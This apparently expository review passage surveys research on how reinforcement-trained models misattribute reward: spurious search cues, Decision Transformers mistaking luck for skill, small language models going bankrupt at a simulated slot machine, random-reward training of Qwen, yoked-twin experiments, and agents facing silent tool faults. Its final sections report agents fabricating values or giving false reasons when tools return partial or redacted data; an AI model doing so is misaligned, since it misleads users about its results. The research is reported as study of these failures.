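In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and the reward depended only on whether its final answer was right. In each training run, they attached an irrelevant cue, which the model could mistake for a reason to act, to all the questions of one kind. On the factual questions, for instance, the cue could be a line of made-up metadata resembling an entry in a web index.

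They then gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the cue. Web searches don't help with these problems, so any extra searches are due to the cue. The table gives the percentage of searches with the cue, then without it.

| Cue attached to factual questions in training | Harder mathematics | School word problems | School word problems, after training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
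| Web-index metadata | 22.6 / 2.7 | 40.1 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Instruction to put the answer between tags | 23.4 / 1.7 | 9.5 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 |
| The word "reference" in brackets | 9.5 / 1.8 | 21.3 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 0.0 |

The largest increase was 39.2 percentage points. For models trained without a cue, adding one in the test produced increases of less than 2 points.

This is a credit error only in a loose sense. Searching did help the model answer factual questions, so the search deserved credit. The error was about when searching helps. In training, the cue and the need for a fact always occurred together, so the reward would have been the same whichever of them had prompted the search. As with the spin, varying the training conditions can separate the two. Yang and colleagues also trained models on data in which some of the questions with the answer-tag cue were mathematics problems. When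 20 per cent were, the cue still added about 12 points to the search rate on the harder mathematics, but at 30 per cent the effect disappeared.

The same procedure did not produce useless Python calls. Cues that suggested code, attached to the mathematics problems in training, made little or no difference when they later appeared on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model's competence with each tool. It had learned to use search well but had made no such progress with Python, so the cues had no successful behaviour to become associated with. Over 30 training updates, its accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions but stayed between 45 and 50 per cent on mathematics.

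The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers attached the code cues to the factual questions, the model was again learning to search well, but these cues later raised its search rate by at most 3.5 points. A pretrained model evidently brings its own associations to the task, somewhat as a pigeon brings its way of looking for food, and more easily learns coincidences that fit them. The claim about competence is less secure because it rests on one tool that the model learned to use well and one that it did not, with a single run in each condition.

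A reward for the final answer does not discourage useless tool calls. The training algorithm samples eight responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose all eight responses to a mathematics problem are correct and four include a pointless search. All eight score 1, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. If only some responses are correct, the algorithm reinforces everything in the correct ones, including any search whose results the model ignored.

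Yang and colleagues therefore added a penalty of 0.5 for each call that a second language model classified as unnecessary. In the example, the four responses with a search would now score 0.5, below the average of 0.75, so training would discourage them. With this penalty, the cue's effect on searching almost disappeared, and accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed about the same or improved.

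It is less clear what the penalty taught the model. In training, the cue never appeared on a mathematics problem, so the model was never penalised for the mistake it made in the test. The penalty must have worked through other cases, such as searches on factual questions that the judge thought a competent model could answer unaided. The model may have become better at recognising when it needs to search, or may just have searched less. Yang and colleagues report results with the penalty only for mathematics, where never searching is the best policy, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

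### Mistaking luck for skill

Some agents credit the wrong action because of what they are trained to predict. A return-conditioned model learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes to predict which action an agent took, given the situation and the total reward that followed. To use the model, one specifies a high total reward and performs the action it predicts. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which processes the recorded episodes much as a language model processes text.

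Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show with a small gamble how this goes wrong. One option always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A third is also a losing gamble and never pays exactly 1. The recorded data contain each option equally often. Among the episodes that earned 1, two-thirds came from the safe option and one-third from lucky gambles. A model asked for a reward of 1 reproduces these proportions, so it gambles a third of the time and averages

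$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)=-0.17$$

More data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. The model has learned which actions tend to precede a reward of 1, but it has to estimate how often each action leads to one.

The same reasoning shows how such a model would do in a degradation test. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it presses a button when asked for a reward is

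$$P(\text{press}\mid\text{reward})=\frac{P(\text{reward}\mid\text{press})\,P(\text{press})}{P(\text{reward})}$$

where P(press) is the frequency of pressing in the data. If the data come from a schedule of free rewards, P(reward | press) equals P(reward), and the model presses exactly as often as the agent that produced the data. Under omission, the result is worse. Suppose pressing brings a reward with probability 0.1 and waiting brings one with probability 0.9, but the recorded agent pressed 99 per cent of the time. Most of the rewards in the data then follow presses, simply because there were so many. The model would press 92 per cent of the time and earn about 0.17 per step, when it could earn 0.9 by waiting. It would persist in an action that prevents the reward even though all its training data came from after the change.

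Paster and colleagues' remedy is to group the recorded episodes by what the agent did, regardless of luck, and label each episode with its group's average reward. Lucky and unlucky gambles then share the label −2.5, so only the safe option matches a request for 1. On the gamble, this method scored the maximum of 1.0, as did an established method that estimates the values of actions, while the Decision Transformer scored −0.02 at best. On a version of Connect Four with an unpredictable opponent, the new method scored 0.99 and the Decision Transformer 0.80.

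### Language models at the slot machine

A language model with fixed weights can still draw wrong conclusions from the results in its context. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six lightweight models from 2024 and 2025 play a simulated slot machine. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. A bet had a 30 per cent chance of paying three times the stake, so it lost 10 per cent on average. A player could win only by betting, but the size and timing of its bets didn't affect the odds.

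The models went bankrupt in 0 to 3 per cent of games when the stake was fixed at $10, and in 5 to 72 per cent when they could choose it. Some of their explanations contain clear credit errors. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku noted that its recent $5 bets had won and its $10 bets had lost, and inferred that smaller bets might help.

The results may not be evidence of such errors, because half of the prompts told the model that a hidden pattern might exist. Lee and colleagues built 32 prompts by switching five additions on or off, and this hint was one of the additions. A model that looks for patterns after such a hint is using the information it was given, much as a person would.

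The hint cannot explain everything. It raised the bankruptcy rate less than telling the model to set its own target or to maximise its reward. In the four models for which Lee and colleagues give the breakdown, 11.5 per cent of games where the model could choose its stake ended in bankruptcy without any of the prompt additions, compared with 59 per cent with all five. Claude also made its remark about smaller bets in a game without the hint.

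The objection applies more strongly to one of the study's main controls. To check that the models were not going bankrupt just because they could bet more, the researchers set the same maximum stake in the fixed and free-choice conditions. Three models still went bankrupt more often in the free-choice condition, but this test used all five additions, including the hint. Without any of the additions, two of the three models never went bankrupt in either condition.

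Even when the prompt contained no hint, a false belief in patterns does not seem to have driven the losses. Lee and colleagues searched the models' explanations from these prompts for words associated with pattern-seeking. When the models could choose their stakes, this language became more common in four models but less common in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two that went bankrupt most often. Talk of winning back losses increased in five of the six. A keyword count is a crude measure, but a model that bets to recover its money is pursuing a bad goal and need not be wrong about what causes a win.

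In another experiment, Llama went bankrupt in 5 per cent of games when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and in 85 per cent when it could choose again every round. Lee and colleagues also told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. With a free choice of stake, bankruptcies then fell from 32 to 2 per cent of games for Gemini and from 15 to 0 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. The statement may have corrected a mistaken belief, or the models may just have taken it as an instruction to stop. Llama still went bankrupt in 47 per cent of games, down from 82 per cent.

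## What happens to a language model trained on rewards that ignore its answers?

The models that played the slot machine had fixed weights, so a win or a loss could affect them only through the text of the game. A reward given during training changes the weights. An experimenter can make such a reward free by scoring every answer with a coin toss instead of checking it. All answers are then equally likely to earn the reward, so ΔP is zero whichever feature of an answer is counted as the action.

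Most researchers who have trained language models on such rewards did not first reward the behaviour they later measured. Their experiments resemble Skinner's, which gave free food to untrained pigeons, more than Hammond's, which gave free water to rats that had worked for it. But a language model already has strong tendencies from pretraining, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text, and free rewards can change some of them a great deal.

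### Why a coin toss should teach nothing

The usual training method in these experiments is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Like the algorithm that trained the web-searching model, it samples a group of responses to each question, often 16, and compares their rewards, which are 1 or 0. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, define the score of response i as, in simpler notation,

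$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where rᵢ is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the G rewards in its group. Training makes a response with a positive score more likely and one with a negative score less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 responses to a question are correct. If the reward follows correctness, each correct response scores 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training moves the model towards the correct answer. If coin tosses decide the reward instead and eight responses win, each winner scores 1 and each loser −1. On average, six of the eight winners are correct, but so are six of the eight losers, so the pushes towards the correct answer and away from it cancel, as they did for the button agent under free reward.

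Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, give a formula that covers the cases in between. If a checker rewards wrong answers with probability ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones with probability ρ⁻, the learning signal is proportional to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

J is ΔP with a correct answer as the action, because P(reward | correct) is 1 − ρ⁻ and P(reward | wrong) is ρ⁺. A model can learn even when the contingency is badly degraded. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, which leaves J at 0.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72 per cent on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 76 per cent under accurate rewards. When they flipped the rewards on half the questions, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

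### The Qwen result

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, obtained a very different result with a closely related model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, with GRPO and rewarded each response with probability 0.5, whatever it contained. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 per cent, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding 0.1, 30 or 70 per cent of responses at random produced similar gains, although some took longer to appear. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse when trained on rewards that did not track correctness.

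Shao and colleagues also tracked how often the model wrote Python code. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. These answers were correct 61 per cent of the time, compared with only 28 per cent for the rest. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6 per cent. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, code also became much more common at first, but then declined as the model got better at solving problems in words.

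Writing more code could account for much of the gain in accuracy. When the researchers made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4 per cent. The same opening lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo2 models. One version of OLMo2 already wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, but those answers were less accurate than the ones without code, so strengthening that tendency would not have helped.

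This explains why more code would help one model and not another, but not why rewards that favour neither code nor words produced more code.

### Clipping

Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, a safety feature of GRPO. GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch of responses. Once the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) has risen or fallen by more than 20 per cent, clipping stops these updates from pushing it further in that direction. Under coin-toss rewards, half the pushes are upwards and half downwards. If a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, clipping blocks the upward pushes, and the downward ones bring it back. The reverse happens below the lower limit.

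For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two effects roughly balance. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts at 0.85. Its upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, and no probability can exceed 1, so clipping never switches off the upward pushes. The probability can easily fall below the lower limit of 0.68, and clipping then switches off the downward pushes, so on average the token becomes more likely. Clipping can therefore reinforce whatever the model was already very likely to write, even though the rewards contain no information.

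To test this, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. None of these versions gave a reliable improvement over 650 updates, while the standard version gained about 21 points. Runs without clipping were erratic, though, and some improved by chance. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping and say they need not reflect any new capability.

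Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment several times and got nearly the opposite result. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They calculate that, at their settings, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because the ordinary part averages zero under random rewards. Over hundreds of updates, a small push that always goes the same way can matter more than much larger ones that cancel. Clipping may make the improvement more likely, but it is evidently not necessary, because both teams saw accuracy rise in runs without it.

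### Questions the model had seen before

A second explanation is that the test problems were already in Qwen2.5-Math's training data. Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the problems. On this account, random rewards made the model more likely to produce answers it had memorised, without improving its reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar switch from reasoning to retrieval.

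Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. The model improved steadily when rewarded for accurate answers, but not when rewarded at random. Shao and colleagues' results on a school mathematics competition fit the same pattern. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, which are newer than all the models' training data, rewards other than those for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

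The arithmetic test isolates memory less well than it seems to. The new problems were long calculations with answers such as 6490.42220471333, and the model was less sure of each token while solving them. Clipping would therefore have had less confidence to strengthen on these problems, whether the model's confidence on MATH-500 came from memory or from skill.

Part of the 21-point gain may also come from how the researchers measured the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much worse when questions are put in the standard chat format, which it had not been trained to use. Most of its apparent progress restored the performance it already had without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the starting scores in this and similar papers, and argue that training should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training. Graphcore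 Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a commentary on the original paper, gives the disputed starting scores as 49.4 and 64.3 per cent. If the higher one is right and the final scores stand, random rewards added 6.5 points and correct rewards 14.2.

### Strong and weak models

Chen and colleagues doubt that memorisation is the main cause, because a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model that had probably seen the same problems did not improve as much. A version of Llama that had learned from a stronger model's answers did improve. They conclude that the gains depend on how good the model already is at the task. Their evidence that memorisation is not enough to produce the gains is stronger than their evidence that the gains can occur without it, because the improved Llama's base model and its teacher both showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

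Their theory of why strength helps compares random rewards with accurate ones. If n of the G responses are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct responses a certain total push, and random rewards lose on average

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

of it (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). For 16 responses, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. The variance shrinks in the same proportion, which helps explain why training was steadier for models that started with high accuracy.

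It does not explain why they got better. The expected loss exactly cancels the push that accurate rewards would have given correct responses, so on average those responses get no push. The formula also gives the same loss for two correct responses as for 14. Chen and colleagues add that when most responses are correct, more of the loss comes from correct answers that go unrewarded and less from wrong answers that are rewarded. That might make the reward errors less harmful, but it still provides no average push toward correct responses.

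### The same coin tosses, different models

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) separated the effect of the answers' quality from the effect of the model that learns from them. It used two of the checkpoints, or saved copies, that OLMo-2's developers had published from throughout its training. One came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly afterwards, early in "mid-training", when the developers switched to more carefully chosen and task-focused text. Each checkpoint wrote answers to newly generated arithmetic word problems, and the researchers attached random rewards to the answers. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, with the same rewards, 16 times each.

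| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Accuracy after best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

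The later checkpoint gained more from either set of answers. Its best run reached 80 per cent using answers from a model that was right 2.5 per cent of the time. Both learners had the same number of correct answers rewarded by chance, so that can't explain the difference between them. The problems were new, so memorised test questions can't explain the gains either.

The instruction given to the model also mattered. Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with strings of random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Training a slightly later checkpoint on its responses to these prompts, again with random rewards, raised its accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent in all 32 runs. The instruction seems to have prompted the model to produce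 something like mathematical reasoning, which random updates could then strengthen.

Results from a wider range of checkpoints fall into three stages. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random ones 4.3. At the start of mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, mostly because four of eight runs ended between 59 and 77.5 per cent.

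The third stage is less well supported than the first two. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. The best-run figures also need care, because picking the best run by its test score uses information about which answers were correct, and the rewards contained none. The averages are a better guide to what random rewards do by themselves, and they are often small.

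This spread fits the other results better than any single mechanism does. Random rewards shift a model in random directions, and if it is already close to a better way of answering, some runs will reach it. Mao and colleagues concede that the improvement could be superficial, with the model merely producing known answers more reliably. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, memorised problems and an unfamiliar format probably account for much of the available improvement, but they can't be the general explanation, because there were also gains on new problems.

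### Dogs with a working panel

In these experiments, no model went from rewards that depended on its answers to rewards that didn't, and there was no comparison model that received the same rewards because of its answers. The study of learned helplessness began with such a comparison. The 1967 experiment by Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, which Schulz recounts, had the same design as the one with rats and a wheel. One dog in each pair could end electric shocks by pressing a panel with its head, while its yoked partner's panel did nothing. A day later, each dog could escape further shocks by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs whose panels had worked learned to jump as well as dogs that had never been shocked, but most of the yoked dogs did not learn.

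Seligman and Maier first concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference. In 2016 they reversed this account and argued that animals become passive by default under prolonged shocks they can't control, and that the dogs with a working panel had learned to overcome this passivity. The two theories differ over whether animals learn something harmful from lacking control or something useful from having it, so telling them apart requires a third group with neither experience.

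### Twin language models

Schulz ran a version of this experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. In a text game, the model answered A or B on each of two turns and could earn a reward at the end. Schulz first trained it to answer B and then A, using examples of the right answer instead of rewards, and then made pairs of identical copies. One copy in each pair had control, receiving a reward with probability 0.9 if it answered B then A and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Its yoked twin received the same rewards as the first copy, whatever the twin answered.

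Answering B on the first turn, the equivalent of pressing the panel, reduced the reward by 0.2. The copy with control still benefited from answering B, since B then A earned 0.7 on average after the penalty, and answering A twice earned only 0.1. For the yoked copy, answering B lost 0.2 and gained nothing. Without the penalty, the yoked copy's answers would not have affected its reward at all, and Schulz could not have seen whether it would press less, as the yoked dogs did.

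Each copy played 512 rounds, in 64 training updates. Across the eight pairs, the copies with control gave the trained answer in 4,039 of 4,096 rounds, or 99 per cent. The yoked copies gave it in 634, or 15 per cent, and answered A twice in 2,369. They mostly dropped the part of the trained answer that cost something and kept the part that was free. (Every update also included practice on a second game, where the right answer was A then B. This may have helped to move the yoked copies towards A on the first turn.)

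The yoked copies therefore did not persist. However, they still controlled their penalties and learned to avoid them. An agent can learn this without learning that its answers have no effect on the reward.

### When free reward strengthens a behaviour and when it erodes it

Schulz's experiment is the closest of these to a classic degradation test, and the trained answer faded within a few hundred rounds. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, however, free rewards made an existing behaviour, writing code, more common. The simplest explanation is that answering B had a small but consistent disadvantage for Schulz's yoked copies, while writing code had none for Qwen2.5-Math.

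If there is no penalty, the rewards don't push the model in any direction on average, and smaller effects determine what happens. Clipping favours whatever is already very likely. Chen and colleagues calculate that, in a simplified model of a single update without clipping, random rewards make a choice between two options slightly more even on average if one has a probability above about 82 per cent, and slightly more lopsided if both are between 18 and 82 per cent. Without clipping, a firmly trained action would therefore tend to weaken. Clipping would counteract this, although chance can outweigh both effects in a single run.

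Free rewards might therefore make a language model's trained action more common, less common or leave its frequency unchanged. None of these outcomes alone shows whether the model has detected the change in contingency. Clipping could cause an increase, and a penalty or a run of chance updates could cause a decline. This is a problem for the usual reading of the test, which treats persistence as a sign of habit and decline as a sign of goal-directed control.

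The amount of chance involved also affects how many runs are needed. Mao and colleagues found that the same checkpoint, trained on identical answers, could improve enormously or hardly at all when only the rewards differed between runs.

### Effects on later learning

Schulz mainly tested whether control changes how fast a model learns afterwards. The copies kept only their weights and learned a new version of the game with different answer tokens. Schulz trained them towards each of the four possible answer sequences in turn and measured how much their expected reward, after costs, improved over 32 updates. On average, the copies with control gained 4.02 percentage points more than their yoked twins (95 per cent interval 2.76 to 5.16), and the difference was positive in all eight pairs. Both groups had reached about the same level by the sixteenth update, so control made the copies learn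 faster but did not raise the level they eventually reached.

The result held when Schulz trained eight new starting models, with an average advantage of 3.02 points, and four versions of a model about three times the size, with an average of 3.90. In the eight new models, the advantage was only 0.61 points, with an interval that included zero, when the new answer was A then B, the reverse of the rewarded one. All the copies had been practising that answer in the second game, so they had less left to learn.

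To test whether control had helped or its absence had done harm, Schulz trained reference copies that received no rewards and did only the shared practice on the second game. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies. The yoked copies gained 0.56 points more, a difference that could easily be chance. Free rewards had hardly affected later learning, so nearly all of the difference between the copies with control and the yoked copies came from control helping.

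This matches the 2016 account in that learning comes from having control. But the yoked dogs did worse than dogs that had never been shocked, whereas the yoked copies did no worse than copies that had never been rewarded. Schulz points out that the revised account of the dogs involves a response to stress, which the copies don't have. The experiment is therefore evidence about what contingent reward does to a network, but little evidence about which theory is right for dogs.

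Much of the benefit seems to come from practice. Because their rewards followed their answers, the copies with control settled on one answer and repeated it thousands of times. Schulz had another set of copies imitate those answers in the same order without receiving the rewards. The imitating copies gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, compared with 3.81 for the copies with control.

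A second experiment removed this difference by giving both copies of each pair the same practice, on answers Schulz had written beforehand. In every update, two of the eight rounds had the answer B then A, and exactly two rounds earned a reward. For one copy, the rewarded rounds were always those with B then A, while for the other Schulz chose them at random. There was no cost. The copies then learned a new game, with three turns and three options per turn, from examples of the right answer. The copy whose rewards had depended on its answers gained 8.67 points more in the probability of the right sequence (interval 7.71 to 9.45), and it gained more than the other copy in all 16 pairs.

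So the link between answer and reward mattered even when the answers were identical and neither copy had chosen them. It changed the direction of the updates. In one copy, all 64 updates made the same answer more likely, while in the other their direction varied. Schulz leaves open whether the advantage requires rewards or only training that pushes consistently in one direction. Results from the copies that only imitated answers favour the second possibility, because their training pushed consistently in one direction without rewards. The second experiment had no reference copies, so we can't tell how much of the 8.67-point advantage came from the benefit of consistent updates and how much from the harm of inconsistent ones.

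The copies' answers before the new task did not predict which would learn faster. On two of the four sequences in the first experiment, the copies with control started behind their twins and overtook them within four updates. But Schulz could predict the advantage from the weights, using a linear approximation of how a training step would change each copy's answers. The predictions for the four sequences ranged from 3.08 to 5.39 points, and the actual advantages from 3.27 to 5.39. Swapping this part of the approximation between twins reversed the predicted advantage.

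The yoked copies learned as readily as the reference copies, which is the most useful finding about persistence. Free reward had made them lose a trained answer but had not made them generally slow to change. Extending this result to large models would be rash, because Schulz trained only some of the weights in two small models, on button games, for 64 updates, and the rewarded answer was one the model already knew. Longer training on free rewards might do more damage, since other kinds of prolonged training on shifting targets damage neural networks.

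### Agents in a trap

Some machine-learning research describes agents that get stuck as having learned helplessness, without making this kind of comparison. In *The Agency Circuit*, Shahid (2026) placed agents in a 20-by-20 grid with a goal worth 10 points and a 5-by-5 trap in the middle, where every step brought a penalty. Two standard agents, one of which also received a bonus for encountering the unexpected, almost never reached the goal and spent nearly entire episodes in the trap. Shahid attributes this to a learned sense of futility that leaves the agent in "paralyzing inaction".

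The agents still had some control, however. Their moves worked the same way in the trap as elsewhere, so enough steps in one direction would have taken them out. Although they could not influence whether their next step in the trap brought a penalty, they could control how many steps they took there. They also had no option to do nothing. In the example Shahid shows, the standard agent goes round in a loop, which looks more like persistence in a useless action than like the passivity of the yoked dogs.

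It is also unclear whether the trap caused the failure. A reward for one square out of 400 is hard for a simple agent to find, and the study includes no identical agent trained on the same grid without the trap. If such an agent also failed to find the goal, the problem would be poor exploration. The size of the penalty is uncertain too. The text gives it as 0.1 and a figure gives it as 2.0, and the larger value would give the agents a much stronger reason to leave.

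Shahid's own agent did learn to escape. It has an extra network that estimates "helplessness" from recent losses, and when the estimate passes a threshold inside the trap, the system forces a random move. Shahid suggests the move restores the agent's belief that its actions have effects. But in a trap five squares wide, a random move can also help an agent leave by breaking its loop. Comparing this agent with one that makes random moves in the trap equally often, but has no helplessness estimate, would show whether the estimate helps.

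One of the later tests did weaken the link between action and effect. In a "sticky" trap, 90 per cent of the agents' moves left them where they were. Shahid's agent usually still reached the goal, and the standard agents never did. But the standard agents had almost never reached it in the original grid either, so their scores could hardly have fallen, and the test can't show how they respond to a loss of control. Testing that would require pairs of agents that can already solve the grid. Both agents in a pair would receive the same penalties at the same moments, but only one could end them by moving.

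## Do language-model agents notice when a tool fails without an error message?

A language-model agent in everyday use normally has fixed weights, so it can adapt to a broken tool only if the text in its context reveals the problem. The model writes a request, such as a command to delete a file or a query to a database. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the request and adds the reply to the context. The model then writes another request or a final answer. It sees the file or database only through what the tools return.

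To break the link between action and result, an experimenter can put a layer of code between the harness and the tool that blocks requests, alters replies or does both. Engineers call this fault injection, and have long used it to test whether ordinary software recovers from failures. The faults that matter here are of three kinds:

- With an explicit error, the reply states that the request failed, for instance because a service timed out.
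- With a plausible wrong result, the reply looks normal but its content is incorrect or incomplete.
- With success without effect, the tool returns its usual success message but has not done what the agent asked.

A tool that reports success but does nothing is the closest match to the action without effect in a degradation test. Other failures are weaker matches because an error message makes the change explicit, and a tool that returns a wrong value may otherwise work. Most experiments have used explicit errors and wrong results, which at least show what kind of evidence agents respond to.

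### Errors and wrong values

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, in 1,920 trials. Each faulty trial contained one fault. A timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter produced an explicit error, while "silent corruption" changed the content of a tool's reply but kept its format, for example by shifting a number by 20 to 60 per cent. Another language model read the request, the reply and what the agent said next, and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. It was not told which trials contained a fault.

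Agents treated the tool's reply as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an explicit error, 58.8 per cent of trials with a wrong value and no error message, and 26.8 per cent of trials where the call had worked. If they raise false alarms at the same rate in every condition, they actually detected about 88 per cent of the errors and about 44 per cent of the wrong values.

An agent can miss a wrong value without being careless. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is obviously wrong, but a share price that is 20 per cent too low may not be. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that an agent's later calls may reveal the true state in time, reveal it only after the error has caused harm, or never reveal it. Two agents can therefore make the same mistake from very different evidence.

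The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and an ordinary model from the same family. After a fault, the reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely to treat the tool's reply as a problem, but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. They recovered no more often. The paper suggests that extra deliberation helps a model find alternatives more than it helps it check results. The reasoning models may also have noticed some problems while reasoning and acted on them without comment. The judge would have counted those problems as missed because it relied on what the agent said.

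A trial counted as a recovery if the files, bookings and other data ended up as they had in a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 per cent of the time, and only a missing tool clearly lowered the figure, to 39.9 per cent. The figure was 60.4 per cent after silent corruption, but the corruption never changed the underlying data, so an agent could tell the user a wrong number and still count as recovered. Each fault also happened only once, and everything then worked normally except when a tool was missing, so the link between action and result was only interrupted.

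### Temporary and lasting faults

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) separated temporary faults, which cleared on half of all retries, from lasting ones, which never cleared. Four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files and databases, and every task had a second route to the answer. The researchers graded 2,100 runs with faults as correct answers, fabrications (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact) or honest failures (the agent said the data were unavailable or gave no result).

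| Fault | Does retrying help? | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Locked database | Half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Partial data | No | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | No | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | No | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
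| Login required | No | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Not found | No | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Script ends with an error | No | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |

Three retries would clear a temporary fault 87.5 per cent of the time, yet agents reached the right answer in only 55 to 60 per cent of runs with temporary faults. Part of this gap is probably because agents would have failed some tasks even without a fault. Across all faults, the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, was right in 18.9 per cent of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 67.6 per cent. Lasting faults were not always worse than temporary ones, because agents could often take the second route.

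Agents had the most honest failures when they were denied access to a file, but the experiment also blocked the obvious repair, changing the file's permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed that repair, DeepSeek-V4's success on these tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2. An agent that gives up on a blocked action may therefore have understood the situation but had no permitted way around it.

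Partial data produced the most fabrication. In one run, a damaged reply contained only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. In 101 of the 324 runs meant to have this fault, it either never occurred or changed nothing, so the 38.3 per cent rate may understate the harm done by data that really are partial. Kaynar and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they kept the fault at the same point in the task and varied only the content of the reply. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2 per cent of runs when the reply was partial, 19.8 per cent when it was empty and 16.0 per cent when it said the data were unavailable.

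Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper divide. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as an account balance, that it could get only from a tool, but the tool never returned a usable one. When the tool's reply had the status "error", the model never misled the user. When the status was "ok" but the value had been replaced by "REDACTED", the model gave a made-up or unusable value, or a false reason for not answering, in 45.3 per cent of cases.

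In Sethi and colleagues' test, truncated replies misled Gemini in only 3.5 per cent of cases, although partial data had been the most harmful fault in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment. The truncated replies broke off before the requested value, so there was plainly nothing to report. An agent given half a sales table, by contrast, can still calculate a total. Agents seem to go wrong mainly when they have something that looks like an answer.

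### Agents that retry

Kaynar and colleagues also counted how often agents retried a call that was visibly failing and would never work. Agents that retried it at most once fabricated an answer in 20.7 per cent of runs, compared with 7.0 per cent for those that retried three or more times. In the latter group, 82.2 per cent of runs were honest failures. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that fabrication usually comes from accepting bad data immediately, and seldom from prolonged attempts to use a broken tool.

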